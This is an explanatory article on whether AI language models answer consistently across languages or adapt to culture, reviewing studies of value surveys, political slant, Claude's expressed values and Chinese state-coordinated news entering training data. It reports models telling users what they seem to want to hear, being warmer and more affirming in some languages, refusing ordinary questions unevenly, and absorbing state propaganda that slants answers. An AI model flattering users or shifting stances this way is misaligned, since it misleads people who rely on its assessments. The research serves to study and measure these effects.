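# Cross-lingual consistency and cultural adaptation in AI alignment

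## What do "consistent across languages" and "responsive to context" mean?

People want AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be consistent across languages and to adapt to culture. A model is consistent across languages if the content of its answer stays the same when only the prompt language (the language the user writes in) changes. It adapts to culture if it changes an answer because the user's context differs. Context means the facts about someone's situation that bear on a good answer, such as country, law, religion, community and stated wishes. Some papers and companies call this kind of adaptation "localization". Both goals are part of the wider problem of alignment, which means shaping a model to behave in line with intended values.

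The definitions of the two demands don't conflict, but in practice a model often meets one at the expense of the other because it usually has little information about a user beyond their language.

### How a model learns, and in which language

In pre-training, developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict each next word (or piece of a word) from the words before it. Each wrong guess leads to a small adjustment of the network's internal numbers. After trillions of words, the model has picked up grammar, facts and many opinions about how people ought to live, but it only continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it how to respond. Developers show it example requests with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then usually collect preference data by having people or other models compare answers, and train the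 model further to produce the preferred kind.

English outweighs every other language at both stages. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their pre-training text, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated it in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages, assuming that unprompted output resembles the training text. For Llama 2, whose developer did publish the mix, the estimate ranked the languages in much the same order as the published figures. English made up an estimated 92.3 percent of the text for Meta's Llama 3.1, 74.9 percent for Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 3, where Chinese made up most of the rest. In Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, the English share was 43 percent. The web's tilt toward English therefore explains only part of the imbalance,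 and developers' choices presumably explain the rest. These are small open models from 2024 and 2025, and the closed models that most people use may have a different mix.

Post-training also favors English. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, call it "predominantly English-centric", and later the same year Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, still found fine-tuning datasets overwhelmingly English. The usual remedy is translation. Baiamonte and colleagues built a collection of half a million examples in five European languages, much of it by translating existing English datasets. For a set of everyday dialogues, they generated new text in each language and replaced the American characters with local names, which probably changes the characters more than the social situations. The English data is itself mostly American. *How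 Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of 21 public post-training datasets, put American English at about 76 percent overall and 87 percent in the safety preference data.

### Four things that can vary

Two answers to the same question can differ in their facts, in practical details that depend on place, in stance and in tone.

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses the share of the human body that is water as its example of universal knowledge. The figure is roughly 60 percent for an adult, so a model that answered 60 percent in English and 40 percent in Korean would be wrong in Korean.

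Their example of a practical detail is the emergency number. The concept is the same everywhere, but the number depends on local rules, so a model that gave everyone the same number would be making a mistake. The line between facts and practical details is not always clear. Guidelines on who needs treatment for osteoporosis differ between countries, even though the question seems factual and doctors everywhere draw on the same international research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that the American guideline combines bone density with a risk tool of about ten variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with around fifty variables on top of bone density, gender and age. A patient near the treatment threshold might get different advice in Boston and Vienna without either doctor making an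 error.

Stance is the position a model takes or implies on a contested question. Suppose a parent writes that their son has just come out as gay and asks what to do. One reply may urge the parent to accept him and to tell him so soon. Another may treat his orientation as a problem for the family to work on, and a third may present both views without choosing. A reply will also contain facts, such as that being gay is not an illness, and local details, such as whether the law puts the son in danger or where the nearest support group meets. Legal danger can justify changing the advice about whom to tell without changing the stance toward the son. It is much harder to decide whether the stance itself may vary with the culture, and philosophers and developers give different answers.

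Tone covers wording, warmth and manners. Spanish makes a writer choose between the familiar *tú* and the formal *usted*, and Korean verb endings mark the relation between speaker and listener. English "you" doesn't require these choices, so consistency across languages cannot mean identical wording. OpenAI allows localization to affect language or tone, but not to change the substance or balance of facts (*Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, 2026). Tone and substance are not always separate, though. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Claude tends to be warmer in Hindi and more rigorous in Russian, so the two may come away with different impressions of how good the plan is.

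### The answer as a function

A little notation makes the two demands precise. Write the answer as

$$A = f(q, l, c),$$

where $q$ is the content of the question, $l$ the prompt language and $c$ the context. The form comes from Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, whose function takes a user persona, a query and a language; here context replaces the persona, because more than a person's identity can matter.

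Consistency asks that for any two languages

$$f(q, l_1, c) \equiv f(q, l_2, c),$$

where $\equiv$ means "has the same content as", whatever the wording. Adaptation asks that

$$f(q, l, c_1) \not\equiv f(q, l, c_2)$$

whenever $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ in a way that matters to $q$. That last condition carries a lot of weight. Nothing about a user's country matters to the water question, and the country settles the emergency number. For the parent's question, people disagree about which parts of the context ought to count.

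Consistency constrains how the answer changes when $l$ varies and $c$ is fixed, and adaptation constrains how it changes when $c$ varies and $l$ is fixed, so one function can satisfy both. For example, $g(q, c)$ can determine the content of the answer from the question and the context, and the model can then express that content in language $l$, so that the content can change with the context but not with the language. A bilingual doctor works in roughly this way when they base their advice on what they know about the patient and give the same advice in either language.

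A model can also pass either test while failing the other. Resck and colleagues describe a model that gives a Mexican user the answer typical of the United States in every language, which is perfectly consistent but ignores the user. In their main example, which shows the opposite problem, a model is told that its user is British, but it answers an ambiguous question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. Because the model was told the user's nationality, they count this as a clear failure to follow instructions.

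Consistency and responsiveness conflict when the model has not been told the context $c$. It then has to estimate $c$ from the conversation, and a short message often contains nothing useful except its language. The content of the answer becomes $g(q, \hat{c}(l))$, where $\hat{c}(l)$ is the model's guess about the user's situation from the language alone. When the language changes, the guess changes, and so does the content. If the model declines to guess from the language, it stays consistent but has no other way to adapt to the user's situation.

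This may explain part of a disagreement among professionals. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether models should answer medical questions alike in every language or adapt them culturally. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers split. The two options conflict only if the model has to infer the patient's circumstances from the language. A respondent who imagined a model that knew the patient's country could reasonably have wanted both.

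### A question in Spanish

Language can be weak evidence of context. Suppose someone types only "What is the emergency number?" in Spanish. The answer is 112 in Spain, but 911 in Mexico and in the United States, where tens of millions of people speak Spanish. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and Mexico alone has more than twice Spain's population, so a model that answers for Spain is probably answering for the wrong country.

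The table compares two crude models. One always gives 911. The other takes Spanish to mean Spain and English to mean the United States.

| The user | Right number | Always 911 | Guesses from language |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Spain, writing Spanish | 112 | 911 | 112 |
| In Mexico, writing Spanish | 911 | 911 | 112 |
| In the United States, writing Spanish | 911 | 911 | 112 |
| In Spain, writing English | 112 | 911 | 911 |

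The model that adapts to language gets one of the four cases right, and the model that never adapts gets two right by luck. The last row matters as much as the others because tourists and migrants also need ambulances, and they often write in a language that suggests the wrong country.

Researchers generally use language as a stand-in for culture, though Danish would be a far better clue than Spanish because most people who write it live in Denmark. Bui and colleagues explain that a prompt always has a language but seldom mentions a health system or a belief. They also warn against relying on language this way, because the same medical question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call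 language a "noisy proxy" but still use it in their tests. Han and colleagues, who worry that a model might give 911 as the emergency number in every language, had to choose one country's answers as correct for Spanish. They chose Spain, so a model that gave the correct answers for Mexico would lose marks.

Instead of guessing, a model can ask for more context or decline to answer, as GPT-4o did on 64 percent of the questions about cities that Veselovsky and colleagues posed without cultural context. Neither helps much when someone needs an emergency number because their kitchen is on fire. The better reply lists the numbers by country, and it can be the same in every language. This works because the list is short, but the parent with a gay son cannot use a long list of what parents in twenty countries might do.

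### One culture everywhere, or values that switch

Models can go wrong in two opposite directions. The first is to give one culture's answers to everybody. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It got the colour right when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, so the model had the knowledge, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. That one culture need not be American. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that 66.5 percent of questions in Arabic received identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries in the test, although people in those countries differ.

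A model's values can also change with the language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers reflect the cultural context of the language used. This may be welcome for a local custom, but it is suspicious for a stance. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) argues that if a model really held a stance as a value, the language of the question would not change it. An Arabic speaker who sometimes writes in English loses out, because the answers then fit Arab norms less well. Anthropic found that the values Claude expresses vary with language, and it is not yet sure how much of the variation is desirable.

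Researchers can disagree about whether it is a failure when a model's answers differ between languages. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared models' answers in English and Chinese. It treats differences between the two as normal and their absence as potentially concerning, because the models may be falling back on one profile whatever the user's background. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* treats a difference between languages as the defect. The two papers assume different kinds of users. A prompt in Chinese rather than English often comes from a different person with a different life, but a bilingual person who switches languages is still the same person.

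An experiment that varies only the language cannot separate these cases, and a high consistency score proves little on its own. In *The Alignment Veto*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was the most consistent model across languages but also among the worst at matching what people in each country think. A better design varies language and context independently. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this by adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to prompts in different languages. If the answers then follow the stated country regardless of language, the paper calls this a form of sycophancy, or telling users what they seem to want to hear. That label is wrong for a question about an emergency number, where both consistency and responsiveness require the answer to follow the stated country. The label fits better when a parent asks for advice about a son, because nationality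 is weak evidence of what a particular parent believes.

### The World Values Survey as a yardstick

To check whether a model's stances fit a country, researchers need a record of what people there think. They most often use the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey that asks adults for their views on work, family, religion, politics and morals. Combined with its European counterpart, it covers 92 countries, with samples that represent each nation by gender, age, education and religion.

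Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) make this comparison in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. For each topic, they take the share of a country's respondents who are in favour. They then ask a model, in a given language, to imagine surveying ten random people on the topic, and count the share of imagined respondents in favour. They consider the model close to the country if the topics that rank high for one also rank high for the other. They too use language as a proxy for culture, so they treat a prompt in Danish as coming from a Dane, and for Portuguese they check whether the answers are closer to those from Portugal or Brazil. They justify this by arguing that real users seldom state their nationality.

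The survey is the best record of its kind, though some scholars doubt that answers from different countries are fully comparable. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a review of over 50 papers, adds that a questionnaire about national values captures only a small part of a culture. A national figure also blends the majority with every minority tradition. And matching a population's views is a strange goal when advising one person. In a country where most people disapprove of homosexuality, a model that matched the survey closely could pass that disapproval on to the parent who wrote in, whatever the parent's own family or congregation believes.

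## Do today's models take different stances in different languages?

Today's models take different stances in different languages on some questions, though the parent with a gay son may get much the same advice in any major language. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, tested nearly the same case by writing to chatbots as a parent who doesn't believe in being gay and whose son says he is. In all six languages tested, ChatGPT advised the parent not to judge the son, urged them to reconsider their views and recommended gay-friendly resources.

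Piper, a journalist, wrote 15 questions, some taken from the World Values Survey and others phrased as requests for advice. Human translators put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each question three times per language. On most questions the answers hardly changed between languages. In every language the models strongly disagreed that men are better suited to leadership than women. When a wife wrote that her husband had hit her for the first time while she was yelling at him, every model told her it wasn't her fault.

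The exceptions are hard to interpret. DeepSeek tried to dissuade a user from joining a protest when asked in Chinese but not in English, while ChatGPT readily gave advice in both. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English, which fits a common view of Chinese culture. But DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently put tolerance and respect first in Chinese. Piper took this as a warning against cultural explanations for what is often random variation. A test with 15 questions and three repeats can detect a reversal of stance but will miss modest shifts, which larger studies do find.

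### The values Claude expresses in real conversations

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published an analysis of ordinary use rather than test questions, covering 309,815 conversations in which people had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude labeled each conversation with the values its responses had expressed, choosing from a list of 339 that included honesty, encouragement and brevity.

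Comparing 339 values one by one would be impractical, so the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. For example, warm responses are often encouraging and less often rigorous, so the researchers could place each conversation on an axis between warmth and rigor. They found four such axes using a statistical technique that compresses many variables into a few.

| Axis | What the two ends mean | Languages at the ends |
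|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Going along with what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm | Arabic (deference), English (caution) |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Positivity and care, or accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic (warmth), English and Russian (rigor) |
| Depth vs. brevity | Explaining in depth, or doing only what the user asked | English (depth), Arabic (brevity) |
| Candor vs. execution | Openness about uncertainty and error, or a polished and confident answer | Dutch (candor), Indonesian (execution) |

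Together, the four axes capture 15 percent of the variation between conversations in the 339 value labels, so they are a rough summary of how Claude behaves. This figure is not the share of the variation that language explains.

People ask for different things in Hindi and in Russian, so the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Differences between languages remained, most clearly on warmth vs. rigor and candor vs. execution. Claude more often affirms people's ideas in Hindi, while in Russian it more often challenges assumptions and asks for evidence. The business plan example illustrates these averages and does not come from an experiment with one plan in two languages.

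Individual conversations vary far more than the averages do, as a comparison between two Claude models illustrates. On deference vs. caution, Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.14 standard deviations toward deference and Opus 4.7 averages 0.24 toward caution. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61 percent of the time.

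Most of what the axes measure is also closer to manner than to stance. Claude could challenge a Russian speaker's argument about abortion more sharply than a Hindi speaker's and still take the same position in both languages.

### Language against the choice of model

In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models from five countries write roughly 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics. Some passages argued for a position, some argued against it, and some were neutral.

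Wang compared each model's neutral passages with its own arguments for and against, rather than using human or machine raters, whose scores depend on where they place the middle. Software turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each combination of model, language and topic, a simple classifier called a linear probe learns to tell the passages in favor from the passages against. The probe then places the neutral passages on a line running from one side to the other, and their position is the neutral point. If a model's neutral passages on immigration fall close to its arguments in favor when it writes in Hindi, but halfway between the two sides when it writes in French, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

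Wang found that the prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variance in neutral points as the choice of model did. The models' neutral points also moved similarly across languages and topics. Each model's shifts had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match). A user who dislikes one model's slant in their language will therefore often find a similar slant in another.

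A separate analysis compared the arguments for each side and rated 14.5 percent of the pairs as lopsided. The lopsided pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and all the models leaned the same way.

The measure has weaknesses. The neutral point is relative to the arguments on either side, so if a model writes only mild arguments against immigration in one language, the neutral point can move even though the neutral passages stay the same. The embedding software could also produce a shared pattern if it handles neutral text differently in different languages. And 74,000 passages over 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic leaves about 30 for each, which is not many for training and testing a classifier.

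Other research finds that language has a large effect, but only on some issues. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 realistic writing requests on 60 political issues from American and Chinese news. Language affected the models' slant most on issues concerning China, above all sovereignty and human rights. On American governance and foreign policy, a model's country of origin predicted its slant better than language did.

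*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) found that portrayals of men and women varied more than four times as much across five prompt languages as across eight models. The way researchers prompted the models made an even larger difference. Models that reproduced a country's gender patterns when asked about them directly leaned toward men when they wrote media texts in the local language.

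### Answers that shift and stay far from local opinion

A model's answers can change with the language without matching the opinions of that language's speakers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in some country rate the acceptability of homosexuality at 2 out of 10 on average, and that a model gives 9 in English and 7 in the local language. The local-language answer is two points closer to local opinion than the English one, but still five points away from it.

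Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found this pattern on a large scale. They put 63 questions from the World Values Survey and the Hofstede Values Survey Module to ten models in 11 languages. They asked each question in the local language with no further instructions, with an instruction to answer as a human, and with an instruction to answer as a person from the country in question. They also asked it in English with the last of these instructions. Repeating each prompt 12 times produced 332,640 responses.

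The models' answers changed with the language. But all ten models, whether from the United States, Europe or China, stayed closest to the values of four of the 11 countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on matters such as social tolerance.

Asking a model to answer as a person from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's survey results than prompting it in the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the result counts against the expectation that prompting in a local language brings out local values.

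Piper saw the same lean in later models. One statement in the World Values Survey is that people who dress, act or identify as the opposite sex should be treated the same as anyone else. The models often declined to answer, but when they answered, they typically strongly agreed, while only 12 percent of human respondents do. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models judge most moral topics to be more acceptable around the world than surveys show. Multilingual models captured the differences between countries no better than monolingual ones.

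More recent models still give different answers in different languages. In an informal test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for their importance and value to society. Homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower in Arabic than in the other languages, and religion scored higher. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech varied comparatively little. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores. The test covered only four languages, and the scores may not predict the advice a model gives. A model could rate homosexuality ten points lower in Arabic and still tell the parent to accept their son.

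### Polyglots or multitudes

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two hypotheses about multilingual models. The polyglot hypothesis is that a model resembles one person who speaks many languages and holds the same opinions in all of them. The multitude hypothesis is that it resembles a crowd of people who each speak one language and have their own opinions.

They tested the two hypotheses with 24 questions from the European Values Study, which human translators had already translated into all eight languages tested. Each question has five answers, mostly ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They combined all 120 orders of the answers with two kinds of label (letters or numbers) and three prompt endings (nothing, a space or a new line), which makes 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages.

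Someone with a settled opinion would give the same answer to all of them. Most of the more than thirty open models fell far short of that, and only seven were consistent enough to study further. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. Merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree" raised the 59 percent to 77 percent.

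To find out how much of the remaining inconsistency goes with language, Labat and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the response $R$ and the language $L$:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L).$$

Here $H(R)$ is the entropy of the responses, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. With three possible answers (agree, neutral and disagree), it ranges from 0, if the model always gives the same one, to about 1.58, if all three are equally common. $H(R \mid L)$ is the entropy that remains once the language is known. For a perfect polyglot, knowing the language doesn't help predict the answer, so $I(R;L)$ is 0. For a perfect multitude, the language determines the answer, so $H(R \mid L)$ is 0.

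The same model can take nearly the same stance in every language on one question and vary more by language on the next. All seven models rejected favoring men over women for jobs in all eight languages. They also agreed that gay couples are as good parents as straight couples in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and language, and the remaining result was neutral.

On whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B's most common answer was to agree in two languages, stay neutral in three and disagree in three. Its responses had an entropy of 1.56 bits, and knowing the language reduced that by 0.51 bits, or about a third. The models' answers also differed by language on whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether adults must care for their sick parents and whether having children is a duty to society.

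This helps explain why Piper found so little variation. Several of Piper's questions concerned equality and violence against women, topics on which developers have trained models hard to avoid causing harm. Duties to parents, work and children get less attention, yet they come up constantly when people ask for advice.

The order of the answer options also changed the models' answers. For four of the seven models, order predicted the response slightly better than language did. Labat and colleagues point out that this comparison favors order, because there are 120 orders but only eight languages. After they corrected for this, language was the better predictor for all seven models. Still, a model that changes its answer about work because the list begins with "disagree" can hardly be said to have an opinion about work.

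### How much of the difference comes from the test?

Similar doubts apply to most research that gives surveys to models. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found evidence against three assumptions behind this research. A model's match with a culture changed with the format of the questions, so it was partly a property of the test. A match on some issues did not predict a match on others, and prompts to take a cultural perspective had erratic effects. Small changes to the method could lead a researcher to quite different conclusions about the same model.

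This weakens the finding by Rigouts Terryn and Bulté that models are closest to four particular countries. Their 12 repeats varied the randomness of the output and the general instructions, which reduces the risk of a chance result but doesn't correct for a format that favors one end of the scale. Different questions might also have produced a different list of countries. The general liberal lean is better supported, because Piper also found it when people asked for advice.

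#### Translation

Even an official translation can change a question. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the World Values Survey asks about "having casual sex" in English, while the German version describes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships and the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. A model that disapproves more in Arabic may be answering a different question. This matters little when researchers compare a model with people who read the same wording, but it makes comparisons between languages unreliable. The human translations used by Labat and colleagues therefore do not fully prevent the problem.

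A second, independent translation is a better check, and Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) used one in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places people on economic and social axes, to five models, including GPT-5.2. They used the official English, Spanish and French versions, then fresh translations of the English, then paraphrases in all three languages, and finally a different questionnaire. Differences between languages persisted throughout, but their size depended on the version, and some shifts changed direction.

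#### Refusals

A model that refuses some questions in one language can appear to take a different stance in that language. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Mistral voted yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh. But it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, so the 82 percent is based on only about 28 answers. Counting the refusals as no votes would lower that figure to about 48 percent and cut the gap between the two languages from 65 points to 31.

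Refusals don't follow a consistent pattern across languages either. Piper found that the models declined borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. In the informal scoring test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite and refused in all 20 of its Hindi samples. A refusal may matter to a user who wanted help, but researchers should count it separately from a change of stance.

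#### Forced choices and wording

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) note in *Only a Little to the Left* that most research on political bias restricts the answers a model can give, and that differences in prompting have led to conflicting findings. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, for instance, told models to reply with only a number. In a normal conversation, a chatbot might describe several views without committing to any.

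Forced-choice questions can create differences between languages, but they can also hide them, since two answers that both count as "agree" can still recommend different things. Piper's open-ended questions produced more variation between languages than the agree-or-disagree ones.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models chose between policy proposals, with a person's political position given as a number on a scale. Adding the words "extreme left" and "extreme right" to the ends of the scale changed the political direction of the choices.

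Models' concrete decisions seem steadier than their questionnaire answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tried five versions of each prompt and found that scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 percent, against 2.5 percent for decisions in realistic scenarios. The paper is also the strongest evidence against large differences between languages, because each model's value profile was almost the same in every language tested, with correlations of at least 0.954. These correlations show that models rank values in much the same order across languages, but models could still endorse the values more or less strongly. If a model rated every value one point lower in Arabic than in English, the correlation would still be 1.

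#### Model judges

Researchers often use another model to score responses, and that model may itself treat languages differently. *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that model evaluators scored responses with identical meanings differently depending on the language. A similar bias could affect Anthropic's study, in which Claude labeled the values in its own conversations. If Claude reads the ordinary politeness of Hindi as warmth, part of the measured gap between Hindi and Russian comes from the labeling. The labels did match what users and staff had already noticed about the different Claude models, which is reassuring, but that check does little to show whether the labels are reliable across languages. Having bilingual people rate a sample of the conversations could resolve much of the doubt.

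Names and turns of phrase can also mislead a judge. A story about a nurse called Mei may look Chinese but otherwise be the same as one about a nurse called Emily. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Shrestha, 2026) examined 89,253 texts that 12 models had written in English, French and Chinese about 18 occupations. Translating the texts made it much harder to tell which language they came from, and hiding the names made it harder still.

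### The differences that remain

A model can answer the same question differently in different languages, though the effect is selective and often small. Labat and colleagues found it across hundreds of variations in format, and Levy Yeyati and colleagues found it with separate translations and two questionnaires, so neither bad translation nor the order of options can explain all of it.

In the Swiss test, leaving out refusals, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes, Claude on 93.8 percent, Llama on 58.3 percent and Mistral on 50 percent. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found very few significant differences between five Western European languages. However, both tests used languages whose speakers live in fairly similar societies, so larger gaps are still possible between, say, English and Arabic.

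*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages and found that switching language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the Political Compass, whose axes normally run from −10 to 10. When the researchers told a model to answer as a left-wing libertarian, it stayed closer to that corner than to the opposite one in every language. They treat language as a major factor in the measurement, not as proof that models adapt their political reasoning to each culture. The results fit better with one broad outlook that shifts slightly with language than with a separate set of values for each language.

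That outlook is liberal on equality and tolerance. This finding is well supported because it appears in both surveys and free-form advice, and in models from several countries. The claim that language matters five times as much as the choice of model is less certain. It comes from one measure, and *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* found that the model's origin mattered more than the language for American issues. Claims about a single language, such as that Spanish makes a model more left-wing, are the weakest because rewording the question can reverse them.

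Even small shifts can change which of two models is further to the left. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested five models, and in four or five of the ten possible pairs, the order in Spanish or French was the reverse of the order in English, although some of those pairs were close to begin with. Most audits of political bias use English. A Spanish speaker who chose a model because an English audit found it centrist could get one that isn't centrist in Spanish, and would probably not notice, because they never see the answers that English speakers receive.

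## Why does the language of a question change a model's answer?

A model tends to answer a question using what it learned from text in the same language. Its Chinese and English training texts differ in size, in the kinds of writing they contain and in who wrote them, so it can answer the same question differently in the two languages even if its developers never intended it to.

### How the prompt's language shapes the answer

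In a model's training text, what usually follows "National People's Congress" differs in content between Chinese and English documents. Many of the Chinese documents are official reports, while an English newspaper may well call the congress a rubber stamp. When someone asks about the congress in Chinese, the model has to continue a Chinese text, so patterns from Chinese documents influence its answer more. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gives much the same explanation, that a model probably relies on the evidence and framings common in the prompt's language.

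Languages are only partly separate within a model, because a single network handles all of them and much of what it learns in one carries over to others. This seems to happen more easily between languages that share tokens, the words, characters or fragments a model divides text into. Chinese, for example, shares many characters with Japanese but almost none with English.

The amount of training text in a language also affects the answer. If there is little, one prolific publisher can supply much of the model's information about a subject. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add that languages differ in how writers conventionally frame an issue, in the vocabulary of their institutions, and in how much supervision the model gets in them during post-training.

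### Scripted news on the Chinese web

The most thoroughly traced case concerns Chinese politics. In the six studies of *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues followed government-written news from the web into training data and then into chatbots' answers. They call news that a state scripts or curates "state-coordinated media".

The study used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It then looked for overlapping text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, with about 189 million Chinese documents. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences that human readers usually suspected copying.

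About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The share is low partly because most web pages have nothing to do with politics. For example, one of the sites that contributed most to the Chinese data is about hair styling. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the keyword. Among those that mention soccer or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

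The matched state-coordinated documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by 41 to one. But other sites copy Wikipedia, and when the researchers searched for its text rather than its web address, the ratio fell to about 12 to one. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because they also identified the state-coordinated documents by their text.

Only about 12 percent of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. Others came from sites such as a machinery company's and one for reading novels, because official phrases spread across the Chinese internet and many web pages combine text from several sources. A developer who blocked every known official site would still collect most of the matched documents.

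CulturaX is public, but the makers of ChatGPT and Claude don't publish their training data. To find out whether commercial models had been trained on the same kind of text, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it came close to reproducing the rest. Five GPT and Claude models did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models were therefore very probably trained on such text, though this alone doesn't show that it affected their answers.

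### What the extra text does to the answers

The ideal experiment would train a large commercial model twice, once with the scripted news and once without it. That would be far too expensive, so Waight and colleagues gave extra training to copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on news that the state controlled but had not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They matched the two kinds of news by broad topic, year and length. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English and used another model to judge whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers.

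After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered almost 80 percent of the questions in Chinese more favorably than the original model did. The figure would have been about 50 percent if the articles had made no difference. It doesn't measure how much the answers changed, but some changed a lot. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model answered that "China is a democratic country".

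Training on ordinary web pages also made the answers more favorable, though less so than training on the scripted news, and the copy trained on those pages still called China an autocracy. So some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and scripted news adds to it. The experiment gave similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment probably overstates how much the same articles affect a commercial model, because text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, and here the scripted news came after all the other pre-training text.

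The change was largest in Chinese and smaller in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of news, they should also be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared the answers in pairs, with both shown in the same language so they couldn't tell which was originally in Chinese. When the question was about China, they picked the answer originally in Chinese as more favorable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

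When a model graded the answers, the pattern also appeared in GPT-4o and two Claude models, and it was stronger in the larger model of each family. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese. National pride in Chinese writing would not explain that, although ordinary Chinese writers may well share their government's sympathies.

Waight and colleagues got the same result with real questions. They used 822 prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of them mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a separate sample of Chinese prompts about politics, they found that people most often asked the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. A slant in the answers can therefore end up in documents that other people read.

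### Press freedom in 37 countries

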